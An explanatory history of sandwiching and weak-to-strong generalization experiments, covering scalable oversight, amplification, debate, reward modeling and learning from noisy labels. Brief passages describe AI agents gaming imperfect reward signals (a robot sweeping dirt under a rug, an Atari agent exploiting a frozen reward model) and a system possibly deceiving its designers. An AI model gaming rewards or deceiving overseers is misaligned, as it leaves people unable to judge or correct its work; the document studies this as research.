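# Origins of sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalization experiments

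## What the two experiments test, and the problem they were built for

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalization are two kinds of experiment in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Researchers use both to study how people can train or steer a system that knows more than they do, and how to find out whether a method for doing so works. Developers train a model by showing it good answers or by rating the answers it gives, which works only while somebody can tell good answers from bad ones. When a model knows more about a task than the people who rate it, some of their ratings will be wrong and they will have no way of noticing.

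Sandwiching is named for the model's position between two groups of people, one more capable than the model at a task and one less capable. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gave the example of a model that writes short computer functions. Expert software engineers first fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own demonstrations and feedback, and the result sets the standard. Then people who cannot program try to match that standard without the engineers' help. They may split the problem up among themselves, or get a model to explain technical terms. Cotra calls a model "narrowly superhuman" if it could outperform some reference group of people at a particular task, and here the non-programmers are the reference group.

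A weak-to-strong experiment replaces the less expert people with a small model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on correct answers to a task, which left it competent but unreliable, and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they separately fine-tuned the larger model on the correct answers. The training on the small model's labels doesn't indicate which ones are wrong. If the larger model still ends up more accurate than the small one, it must have correctly answered some questions that the small one gets wrong.

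The small model in this arrangement is the weak supervisor, and the larger model trained on its labels is the strong student. The larger model's score after training on correct labels is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything that model could do on the task. Weak-to-strong generalization is the name for the result in which the student beats its supervisor. To say by how much, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

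PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only equals its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. The PGR doesn't show the size of the gap. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling model 90%, a gain of one point also gives 0.5, and one point may be noise. Calculating the PGR also requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that nobody will have them for tasks that people cannot evaluate, and they used them only because today's tasks allow it.

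The two experiments test different remedies. In sandwiching, the less expert people get help until their judgments are good enough. In the basic weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor gets no help, so any improvement has to come from how the student generalizes. Burns and colleagues hoped for such improvement because a model trained on a vast body of text may already have learned much of what the task requires, in which case the labels need only show which task to do. Getting a model to use what it has already learned, rather than teaching it something new, is called elicitation. The danger is that the student learns to imitate its supervisor's errors too, since training rewards it for matching the supervisor's labels.

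### Too little time to judge

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not reliably judge unaided. The term is older than either experiment and first referred to a somewhat different problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office cleaning robot whose real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting its work for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot trained on those signals may sweep the mess under the rug.

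The weak party here is a user who would judge soundly with enough time but doesn't have it. Amodei and colleagues therefore cast the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that acts in some environment, by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In the combination, the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, though the researchers still evaluate it on all of them. In one version those attempts are chosen at random, and in another the agent can request the reward where seeing it would be most useful.

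A chain of proxies could help the overseer. An agent might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection quite well, and then that checking for dirt predicts that answer, so it would need very few inspections. Amodei and colleagues also listed distant supervision, in which people supply rough hints or rules that generate many weak labels. They cited existing work on weakly supervised learning, so alignment research on this problem was linked to the machine-learning literature on weak labels from the start. A third suggestion was hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a top-level agent assigns subtasks to other agents and rewards them for completing them.

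"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) proposed modest experiments but ran none of them. The first was to balance a pole on a cart with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes. Atari games would come next, then something like robot locomotion with a human giving the rewards. The lower reference point was an agent that discards the unlabelled episodes, and the upper one was an agent that sees every reward. The goal was to get from the lower level of performance close to the upper one. Performance gap recovered (PGR) also compares a result with a lower and an upper reference point, but in the 2016 proposal the problem was too few labels, and every label the agent saw was correct.

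Machine-learning researchers studied this version of the problem in its own right. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* starts from the fact that robots in the real world often have no reward to learn from, because the reward may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as the user's emotional state. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, looked for ways to train agents from logged data with as few human reward annotations as possible. In both papers, reward information is expensive or missing, but the people who could supply it are able to judge the task.

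Later papers distinguished between lacking the time to evaluate a system's work and lacking the ability to judge it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures (2021)* treats semi-supervised learning as a useful first step for saving human effort, but argues that with a sufficiently intelligent system the issue becomes one of safety, because the designers could no longer tell whether it was deceiving them. *AI Alignment (2023)*, a survey, lists the high cost of frequent evaluation separately from the inherent difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* defines the problem only in terms of supervisors whose models exceed them in capability or knowledge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy (2024)* describes scalable oversight as a less capable evaluator overseeing a more capable model, and cites the 2016 paper for it. This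 attributes a later meaning to the 2016 paper, whose overseer only needed more time, which would not be enough for a non-programmer to review code as an expert would.

### Keeping the overseer ahead

A footnote in the 2016 paper credits its discussion of semi-supervised reinforcement learning to an informal essay on AI Control, the blog of Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper and was then working out a more ambitious plan. Christiano (2017) described a bootstrapping procedure in slides from January of that year. An expert trains a weak agent, and the two then work together and think for longer to find better decisions than the expert would have found alone. Those decisions are used to train the next agent, and the cycle repeats. The slides list semi-supervised learning among the problems still to solve, along with the requirement that the expert be able to train a weaker agent.

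At every step of this plan, the overseer is supposed to be stronger than the agent it trains. People are weak only compared with the final agent. Christiano wanted to prevent the situation that a weak-to-strong experiment deliberately creates, in which the trainer knows less than the trainee throughout.

An overseer may be unable to judge an agent's work even when it is smarter than the agent. *Informed oversight*, a page on Arbital, a website that collected writing on alignment, considers a strong agent that rewards a weak one for its output. While producing that output, the weak agent may have had thoughts that the strong one never had. If it hands over a partly filled Sudoku grid, it may already have solved the whole puzzle and know that the grid can be completed, while the overseer would have to solve the puzzle to find out. Similarly, an agent can plagiarize a drawing after seeing a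 single picture, but an overseer would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to be sure it is original.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had meanwhile shown that people could supervise tasks they could not perform. Non-experts compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and their comparisons shaped the agent's reward. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robotics tasks tested, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. This tested supervision by actual non-experts, but they needed no expertise to recognize the behaviour, since anybody can see whether a robot has done a backflip.

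### Three proposals from 2018

Three papers of 2018 went after the harder case, in which people cannot recognize good work without help.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the bootstrapping plan into an algorithm, Iterated Amplification. The weak party is a human expert, H, who faces questions too large for one person, such as evaluating a design for a city's transit system. H breaks the question into smaller ones, several copies of the current model, X, answer those, and H combines the answers. X then learns to predict the combined answer. At first X answers at random and gives H no useful help, so X can learn only what H can answer alone. H can then answer slightly harder questions with X's help, and X learns those too. To save human effort, another model learns to imitate H's part and generates most of the training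 data.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei used five algorithmic puzzles and replaced the human, H, with a hand-written program. In one puzzle, the model gets a rule for shuffling up to 64 items and must find where an item ends up after many shuffles. The program splits a question about 40 shuffles into two questions about 20. It never has to work out the answer to the full question, and X has to learn the rest. The researchers compared amplification with training the model directly on correct answers, which serves the same purpose as the strong ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment. Amplification solved all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the puzzle, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples.

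That is good evidence that the training loop can be stable when nobody supplies the final answers. But the three researchers acknowledged that their results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The hand-written program also never made a mistake, so the puzzles could not show what happens when a supervisor's contribution is wrong.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed keeping the human as a judge while two AI systems argue. Each system states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. The paper uses a question about prime numbers to illustrate how much a limited judge might be able to decide. One debater states how many primes there are below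 a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for one of the halves must be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then has to give a count for part of that half, and the range keeps shrinking until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to reasonably quick computations can solve any problem in PSPACE by refereeing a debate. In complexity theory, PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same kind of judge checking a proposed answer can handle only problems in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and the judge never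 errs, and Irving and colleagues called it an analogy.

Their experiment used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with a small neural network as the judge. Given six random pixels of an image, the network classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two players could see the whole image and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. When both players had to commit to their digits in advance, the correct digit won on 88.9% of the images. An image counted as a win only if the correct digit beat all nine wrong ones. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate. When the player arguing for the wrong digit could change its claim halfway through, the six-pixel debate figure fell to 74.4%.

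The debaters were an untrained search procedure that tried out thousands of continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. People also played a related game, arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, but only informally. Irving and colleagues explained that they wanted to study systems more capable than people, but existing systems were mostly weaker, so they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more" by giving the debaters information that the judge could not see.

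In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the weak party is a user, who gets help from an earlier agent. In reward modeling, a user's feedback trains a model of what the user wants, and that model then rewards an agent. When the work becomes too difficult for the user to assess, an agent trained the same way on a simpler task helps assess it. For example, if the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading whole novels to rate them would be slow and expensive, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and track how the characters develop. The user rates the novel with this help, the ratings train the agent that wrote it, and that agent can then help with a harder task.

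The scheme assumes that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues conceded that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving one, but argued that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation. They left open whether an early assistant's mistakes grow as they pass to later assistants.

They did not test the recursive part, and proposed it as a research direction with no guarantee of success. One graph in the paper, taken from earlier work by Ibarz and others, does show what can happen when the supervisor is flawed. Ibarz and others froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch on an Atari game. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its score in the game collapsed. An agent that trains hard against a fixed, imperfect reward model can end up worse than when it started,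 which is the opposite of what researchers hope to see in a weak-to-strong experiment. The two set-ups differ, because the Atari agent could search for behavior that the reward model overrated, and a student that learns from a fixed set of labels cannot. Still, the result is a reason for caution about any plan to train a reward model on weak labels and then use it to train an agent.

### Why the central question stayed open

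In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with human participants. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts (2023)* describes their experiments as small-scale human debates, mainly over simple but counterintuitive physics questions, many of them from the book *Thinking Physics*. A serious problem was that a debater on the wrong side could build an argument so long and tangled that the debater on the right side had no short reply. This is evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The stronger parties, the debaters, were also people, so the experiments tested the rules of debate on human judges but did not include an AI system that knew more than its supervisor.

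Burns and colleagues later divided the earlier work into research that addressed the central challenge but was limited to theory and toy problems, and research that studied people supervising current models without addressing that challenge. They had an interest in this division because their own experiment fills the gap, but the 2018 papers support it. A direct test needs a model that already knows things its supervisor does not, a supervisor who makes the mistakes that real supervisors in that position make, and an answer key withheld from the supervisor. The model in the amplification puzzles began by answering at random, so it had no knowledge to elicit. The judge in the digit game was handicapped by a mask over the picture, which is easier to overcome than a lack of understanding because showing the judge the right pixel is enough.

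The weakness of the models mattered as much as the simplicity of the tasks. If a rater's labels are right 95% of the time and a model's own knowledge would get it to only 70%, the model is usually wrong where the two disagree, and the best it can do is copy the rater. If the model could reach 98%, some of the disagreements are corrections of the rater's mistakes. A researcher needs the second kind of model to see whether training on the labels preserves those corrections or removes them. In 2018 there were few tasks on which a general-purpose model could do better than its raters and for which no simple score existed. Go programs had passed the best players, but the rules of Go determine who wins, so nobody has to judge. Cotra wrote in 2021 that work of this kind had only very recently become possible, and mostly inside industry laboratories.

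Large pretrained models also changed what researchers were willing to assume. In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, a post on Arbital, Christiano advised his colleagues to assume they could train systems for tasks where they could give feedback, but not to rely on strong assumptions about the systems' internal representations. The weak-to-strong experiment relies on such an assumption, that the strong model already represents the task well enough for poor labels to bring it out. Christiano's caution made sense for a plan that had to work on unknown future systems, but an experiment can make this assumption because it tests whether the assumption holds.

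Asking whether the experiments of 2021 and 2023 were new is too broad a question, because five different things can be new in a piece of research. One is the problem. An earlier clear statement of the problem is enough to show that it isn't new, and the papers of 2018 described the problem of supervising systems beyond human judgment at length. Another is the experimental design, which covers who supplies the labels, who learns from them, and what the researchers compare the result with. Showing that a design is old requires an earlier experiment with the same parts in the same roles, not just a similar concern or goal.

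A measure such as PGR can be new even if every quantity in it is familiar, or it can be an old measure under another name. The method is whatever the researchers do to improve the result. Burns and colleagues, for instance, added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, and said that it resembled work from 2004. The finding is what the experiment showed. It can be new even when the method is old and the design is borrowed, if nobody had tried the method on models of that kind, and a new design can lead to a result that everyone expected.

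## Learning from missing and wrong labels, 1965 to 2023

Machine-learning researchers were training models on scarce and unreliable labels decades before anyone tried to supervise a model more capable than its trainers. People could have labelled the data correctly, but researchers usually avoided this because labelling by hand is slow and expensive. Some of the resulting models were more accurate than the labels they were trained on, which is the effect weak-to-strong experiments test for.

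### Filling in missing labels

The oldest semi-supervised learning method is self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled examples as if they were labels. In 1965, H. J. Scudder analysed pattern-recognition machines that learned from their own decisions instead of a teacher's answers.

David Yarowsky applied the idea to language in 1995. His program had to work out which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence used, such as whether "plant" meant a factory or a living thing. According to *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014), the program trained a classifier on a short list of labelled seed sentences and used it to label the unlabelled ones. It then extracted new rules from the enlarged set and repeated the cycle until the results settled.

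The procedure works because unlabelled text shows which words occur together, even though the classifier's guesses add no outside information about any single sentence. If the seed sentences link "manufacturing" with the factory sense, the program can label other sentences that mention manufacturing. Some of those also contain "workers", so "workers" becomes evidence for the factory sense even in sentences without "manufacturing". Mistakes spread in the same way, because a wrong guess in one round becomes training data in the next.

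Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell's co-training (1998) trains two classifiers on different parts of each example. For a web page, one might use the words on the page and the other the words in links to it. Each classifier labels examples for the other. If a page's text is ambiguous but a link to it is clear, the link classifier can supply a label that the page classifier could not have predicted. This works best when the two parts are independent within each class, because the link classifier's mistakes are then unrelated to the words on the page. Such random mistakes do much less harm than systematic ones.

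In 2004 Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio found a use for unlabelled examples that doesn't involve labelling them. Their method, entropy minimization, adds a penalty for uncertain predictions to the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. If the model gives class k the probability q_k, its uncertainty is the entropy:

H(q) = −Σ q_k log q_k

With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each a probability of 50%. It is 0.33 at 90% and 10%, and 0 when the model is certain. Reducing it pushes each prediction further in the direction it already leans. If the model's boundary between two classes runs through a dense cluster of examples, many predictions are close to 50%, so the penalty tends to move the boundary to where there are few examples. That helps if the gaps between clusters are also the borders between classes. Otherwise the model becomes more confident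 in its mistakes. The confidence term of Burns and colleagues resembles this 2004 work.

Dong-Hyun Lee's pseudo-labels (2013) achieve a similar effect more simply. During training, the label for each unlabelled example is the class to which the model gives the highest probability. If the model gives "7" a probability of 60%, the next update pushes that probability towards 100%, which also lowers the entropy. Reed and colleagues report that Lee used this method to improve the recognition of handwritten digits when few of them had labels. But a model produces poor labels early in its training. In preliminary experiments for *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues found that such methods worked less well on ImageNet, a large set of categorised photographs. They preferred a separate teacher that had finished training before it labelled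 anything.

*Weakly Supervised Learning Creates a Fusion of Modeling Cultures* (2021) points out that most semi-supervised algorithms assume labels are missing completely at random. When that assumption is false, these algorithms can do worse than training on the labelled examples alone. The assumption fails when an overseer can judge only the easy parts of a task, because the unlabelled examples are then the hard ones.

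### Random errors and learnable errors

When labels are wrong rather than missing, the number of errors matters less than whether they follow a pattern. Take a task with two classes in which the input x determines the true label y. Somebody flips each label with a probability of 30%, regardless of the input. With ỹ as the label in the training set, for every x:

P(ỹ = y | x) = 0.7

P(ỹ ≠ y | x) = 0.3

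The true label is therefore the more likely one for every input. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would assign 70% to the true class and 30% to the other. If it always chose the more likely class, it would match all of the true labels but only 70% of the labels it learned from.

With enough data, a model can get close to this by averaging. In a group of examples so alike that the model treats them the same, a single noisy label is right 70% of the time. The majority of three labels is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven 92%. With a hundred labels, the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. The argument holds for any flip rate below 50%, although a higher rate requires more data. It also assumes that the model averages, but a large network can instead memorize individual training examples with their flipped labels, which is why researchers often stop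 training early.

Now suppose that 30% of the labels are wrong because the labeller follows a rule, g, that fails on a recognizable 30% of inputs. The rule might mark every film review containing the word "terrible" as negative, including those that praise a terrible villain. In this case:

P(ỹ = g(x) | x) = 1

The labels are always wrong on the inputs where g fails, so averaging over similar examples gives the same wrong answer. A model that fits these labels perfectly has learned g and therefore scores 70%. More data makes the model match g more closely but doesn't make it more accurate.

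Errors of this kind are instance-dependent noise: the chance of an error depends on the example. In less extreme cases, a perfect fit picks the wrong class wherever that chance is above 50%, and the model can end up worse than its labels. Suppose 60% of the examples are easy and mislabeled 10% of the time, while the other 40% are hard and mislabeled 60% of the time. Overall, 30% of the labels are still wrong. A model that always chooses the more likely label gets every easy example right and every hard one wrong, so it scores 60%, ten points below the labels.

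People and small models tend to fail on particular kinds of examples, so their errors are probably closer to the learnable kind. Burns and colleagues later tested how the type of error affects a student. If the errors are learnable, a student can beat its supervisor only by not fitting some of the wrong labels. That can happen if the true pattern is easier for the student to learn than the pattern of errors, for instance because of its earlier training.

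Some theoretical results are more encouraging, but they rely on information that a single weak supervisor doesn't provide. Weak supervision often combines several cheap sources of labels, and *Lifting Weak Supervision To Structured Prediction* (Vishwakarma, Roberts and Sala, 2022) describes the standard procedure. Hand-written rules, small programs, database lookups or pretrained models each give a noisy label for every example. A statistical model estimates each source's reliability from these labels alone and combines them into one label per example, and an ordinary model then trains on the combined labels. For tasks with two classes, this sometimes gives nearly the same accuracy guarantee as clean labels would, and more unlabelled data can make up the difference. But the reliability estimates depend on how the sources agree and disagree. If all the sources share a mistake, their agreement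 makes them look reliable, and if there is only one source, there are no other labels to compare it with.

In *Strength from Weakness*, Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020) studied how to learn from a few correct labels and many weak ones. They mention medical images, which medical students label for less money than doctors but less accurately. The students and doctors resemble the non-experts and experts in a sandwiching experiment. The paper's algorithm first learns useful features from the weak labels and then trains a predictor on the correct ones. With n correct labels alone, the excess error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many labels. Robinson and colleagues proved that if the number of weak labels grows at least as fast as n², the error can shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, so about ten times as many correct labels are enough.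 This requires the features that predict the weak labels to be useful for the real task too. The algorithm also needs some correct labels, whereas the student in a weak-to-strong experiment is trained only on weak ones.

### A loss that discounts the labels

Reed and colleagues changed the training loss so that a label counts for less when it conflicts with the model's own prediction. Let t_k be 1 for the class that the label names and 0 for the others, and let q_k be the model's probability for class k. In the form that training minimizes, their soft bootstrapping loss is:

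L_soft = −Σ [β t_k + (1 − β) q_k] log q_k

With β = 1, this is the ordinary loss. A lower β mixes in more of the model's prediction. In the hard version, the model's most likely class replaces its probabilities. Multiplying out the soft version gives β times the ordinary loss plus (1 − β) times the entropy. Reed and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to entropy minimization.

Suppose a digit is labelled "7", but the model gives "1" a probability of 90%. In the hard version with β = 0.8, the target is 80% "7" and 20% "1". The label still has more influence than the prediction, but less than in ordinary training. Most similar digits will be labelled "7" if this label is right and "1" if it is wrong, so training on them will push the model towards the correct answer. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

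They tested the loss on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits that Irving and colleagues later used for debate. They changed some of the labels, always giving a particular digit the same wrong label, and varied the fraction they changed. They first trained the networks on the noisy labels in the ordinary way and then switched to the new loss. The hard version gave much higher accuracy than ordinary training, while the soft version was only slightly better overall. The chance of a wrong label didn't depend on how the digit was drawn, so the true label remained the most common one as long as fewer than half of the labels were changed. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the loss corrects errors that are predictable from the image.

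The gains on other data varied widely. On faces labelled by emotion, where people often disagree, the hard version raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%. On finding people in photographs where annotators had missed some of them, it raised average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 30.9% to 44.6%, though an existing trick, ignoring the model's four most confident detections during training, already reached 44.1%. On a task with 200 kinds of object, the score rose from 39.8% to 40.3%.

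### Students that beat their teachers

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the purpose is to get a model that needs less compute to run but is almost as accurate. The outputs are often soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for every class, so the label for a photograph of a wolf also indicates that it looks somewhat like a dog.

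In 2018 Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained born-again networks, students with the same architecture as their teachers, and the students outperformed the teachers. In 2020 Li Yuan and colleagues reversed the usual direction of distillation and used a small network's outputs to help train a larger one. The larger network did better than it had with the correct labels alone. They attributed the gain to soft labels, which discourage overconfidence by giving some probability to the other classes. A fixed smoothing rule can do the same without a teacher. If so, a strong student may improve for reasons largely unrelated to what its weak teacher has learned. The larger network also had the correct labels throughout, so it didn't depend on the teacher for the right answers.

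Xie and colleagues at Google gave the student more than seven times as many parameters as its teacher. They trained the teacher, which had 66 million parameters, on the labelled ImageNet photographs. They then filtered a collection of about 300 million other photographs down to 81 million distinct ones and had the teacher label them. The student, with 480 million parameters, trained on both sets of labels. The researchers called the method Noisy Student because they randomly distorted the student's images and switched off parts of its network during training. The teacher had labelled undistorted images with its whole network active, so the student had to match those labels under harder conditions.

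The teacher's architecture reached 85.0% on ImageNet when trained on the correct labels. The first student scored 87.6%. It then became the teacher for another network of the same size, which scored 88.1%. A third round, with more of the newly labelled images in each training step, raised the score to 88.4%. The previous best result, 86.4%, had used 3.5 billion tagged Instagram photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are especially hard for image classifiers, Noisy Student scored 83.7%, while the same large network without it scored 49.6%.

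The large network scored 85.5% when it trained only on the correct ImageNet labels, so only 0.5 of the 3.4-point gain came from the larger network and 2.9 came from the training method. In a weak-to-strong experiment, that 85.5% would be the strong ceiling. The first student already exceeded it because it still trained on the correct labels, along with millions of additional photographs.

The noise also mattered. In a separate test, a medium-sized network taught another of the same size. Training on the correct labels alone gave 84.0%, Noisy Student gave 85.1%, and Noisy Student without noise on the additional photographs gave 84.3%. With only 1.3 million additional photographs, the student without noise scored 83.2%, slightly below the 83.3% from correct labels alone. Xie and colleagues suggested that a student without noise tends to copy its teacher, because a perfect copy already matches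 all the soft labels and has nothing more to learn from them.

### Language models trained on hand-written rules

Noisy Student kept the correct labels in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2020) removed them and trained RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model with about 125 million parameters, on labels from rules. For example, one rule labels a review as negative if it contains "terrible". If several rules match a text, it gets the majority label, and if none match, it gets no label.

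Their method, COSINE, first fine-tunes the model on the rules' labels and stops after relatively few steps, before it has learned the rules' mistakes too well. The model then labels all the texts itself, including those the rules left unlabeled, and continues training on its own predictions. COSINE uses soft labels, gives more weight to confident predictions, and leaves out those below a confidence threshold. Another term in the loss brings the model's internal representations of texts closer together if they have the same predicted label and pushes them apart if they don't. A third term penalizes overconfidence, the opposite of entropy minimization, because the threshold removes wrong predictions only if they tend to have low confidence.

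The table below gives accuracy in per cent for five of the seven datasets. Coverage is the share of training texts that match at least one rule. The last column applies the PGR formula, with the rules as the supervisor and the model trained on correct labels as the ceiling.

| Dataset | Coverage | Rules alone | Fine-tuned on rule labels | COSINE | Fine-tuned on correct labels | PGR of COSINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
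| AG News (news topics) | 56.4 | 52.3 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 0.90 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 87.5 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 90.5 | 94.3 | 0.84 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 82.8 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 0.95 |
| TREC (types of question) | 95.0 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 96.7 | 0.61 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 85.9 | 46.5 | 44.8 | 54.4 | 79.7 | 0.24 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the rules' labels mostly reproduced the rules, as expected from the argument about learnable errors. It beat the rules by less than two points on IMDb and TREC and did worse than them on ChemProt. The gain was larger on AG News, but the rules there cover little more than half of the texts, so a model can gain a lot just by answering where no rule applies. COSINE recovered much more of the gap on most of these tasks, although its lead over the best competing method was only 0.9 to 3.9 points.

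When Yu and colleagues randomly changed fewer than 40% of TREC's correct labels, COSINE came close to a model trained on the correct labels. But it finished 14 points below that model when it used labels from the rules, which are wrong on about 36% of the TREC questions they cover. The rules repeat the same mistake on similar questions, while random changes spread the errors across TREC's six classes. Even when 40% of the labels are changed at random, each question has a 60% chance of keeping its correct label and only an 8% chance of getting any particular wrong one.

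### How much the clean examples contributed

Yu and colleagues presented COSINE as a method that needs no correct labels. They estimated that an ordinary model would need about 750 correct labels to match it on AG News. In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu, Shen and colleagues objected that COSINE and similar methods do use correct labels, in the validation set. Researchers keep the examples in this set out of training and use them to choose settings and decide when to stop. The AG News validation set contains 12,000 correctly labeled examples.

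Zhu and colleagues tested five methods on eight English datasets, using RoBERTa-base as the underlying model. The tasks included sorting texts by topic or sentiment, identifying relations between things mentioned in a sentence, and finding names. One method was ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. L2R and MLC use the validation examples to reweight or correct the weak labels, while BOND and COSINE are forms of self-training. The researchers measured each method's gain over the weak labels.

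With a clean validation set, all five methods beat the weak labels. When the validation labels were also weak, the methods that could run this way barely beat the weak labels, and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. A model that fits the rules well will score well on validation labels produced by the same rules, so those labels can't show when the model has started to copy the rules' errors.

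A handful of clean examples was usually enough for the methods to beat the weak labels, and the benefit mostly levelled off at about 30 per class. But the same examples were often more useful as training data. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the clean examples alone, it overtook COSINE on most of the classification tasks with 10 to 20 examples per class, though COSINE did better with fewer than five. On OntoNotes, one of the name-finding tasks, RoBERTa needed 400 clean sentences to overtake COSINE, only 0.3% of the number of weakly labelled sentences that COSINE trained on.

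Zhu and colleagues also combined weak and clean labels, using ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the clean ones. This did about as well as COSINE and L2R, or better, even when those methods got the same extra training. With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 clean sentences for the name-finding tasks, starting with weak labels improved the result by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets compared with using the clean examples alone.

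These results undermine the case for complicated methods when people can label a few dozen examples correctly. A model can still learn to do better than its labels, as happened with all five methods when the researchers had clean examples for choosing the settings. The difficulty is finding the right settings and the right moment to stop training. Somebody supervising a task that nobody can judge would have no clean examples to use for this or to train on directly.

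Zhu and colleagues also looked at why ordinary fine-tuning can beat the weak labels. They compared RoBERTa-base with two versions pretrained on only 1 million and 10 million words. The versions with little pretraining learned the weak labels faster than the correct ones and struggled to beat the rules at any point. The fully pretrained model agreed more with the correct labels than with the weak ones early in training, although it had seen only the weak ones. Later it began to repeat more of the rules' errors. This supports the idea that pretraining makes the true pattern easier to learn than the errors, at least for a while.

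Clean examples helped most when they contradicted the rules. Performance fell substantially when more than 70% of the clean labels matched the weak ones, and was best when about half did. Zhu and colleagues tested mainly labels from simple rules, and none written by large language models, which other researchers had begun using for weak supervision in 2022.

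## The 2021 proposal to align narrowly superhuman models

In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a blog post called *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The researchers who trained models on poor labels could usually have paid for better ones, but that is not an option when the model may know more than the people who would write the labels. Cotra tried to persuade other alignment researchers to start practising on such models immediately. She reported no experiment, and she spoke only for herself, since Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to prioritise this kind of work.

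Her main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illnesses and their symptoms, and Cotra suspected that it could give better health advice than people would get by asking on Reddit or Facebook. But its training had only taught it to continue a text plausibly, so it tended to answer as a random internet user might. Cotra asked how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get the best advice it could give, and how they could tell that they were getting it.

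All this assumes that GPT-3 has the medical knowledge. One commenter on the post described two extremes. GPT-3 might have a fairly accurate picture of medicine, plus a separate picture of how people on the internet get it wrong. Or it might have absorbed true and false statements alike, with no way of telling them apart. In the second case, only an outside source of medical truth could improve its advice, and a project like Cotra's would fail. The commenter guessed that the truth was somewhere in between. Cotra replied that she was looking for tasks where a model's poor performance seemed to come mostly from misalignment rather than lack of ability, though she admitted that both terms are fuzzy.

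### The formula and its conditions

Cotra offered a formula for generating projects. Researchers first choose a "fuzzy" task, such as summarizing, giving advice or telling stories, for which nobody can write an adequate automatic score. Go is not fuzzy because it has a clear winner, even though top players might not recognize a program's best moves as good. There should also be some evidence that, with the right training signal, an existing model could do the task much better than a chosen group of people. Her usual example of such a group was workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

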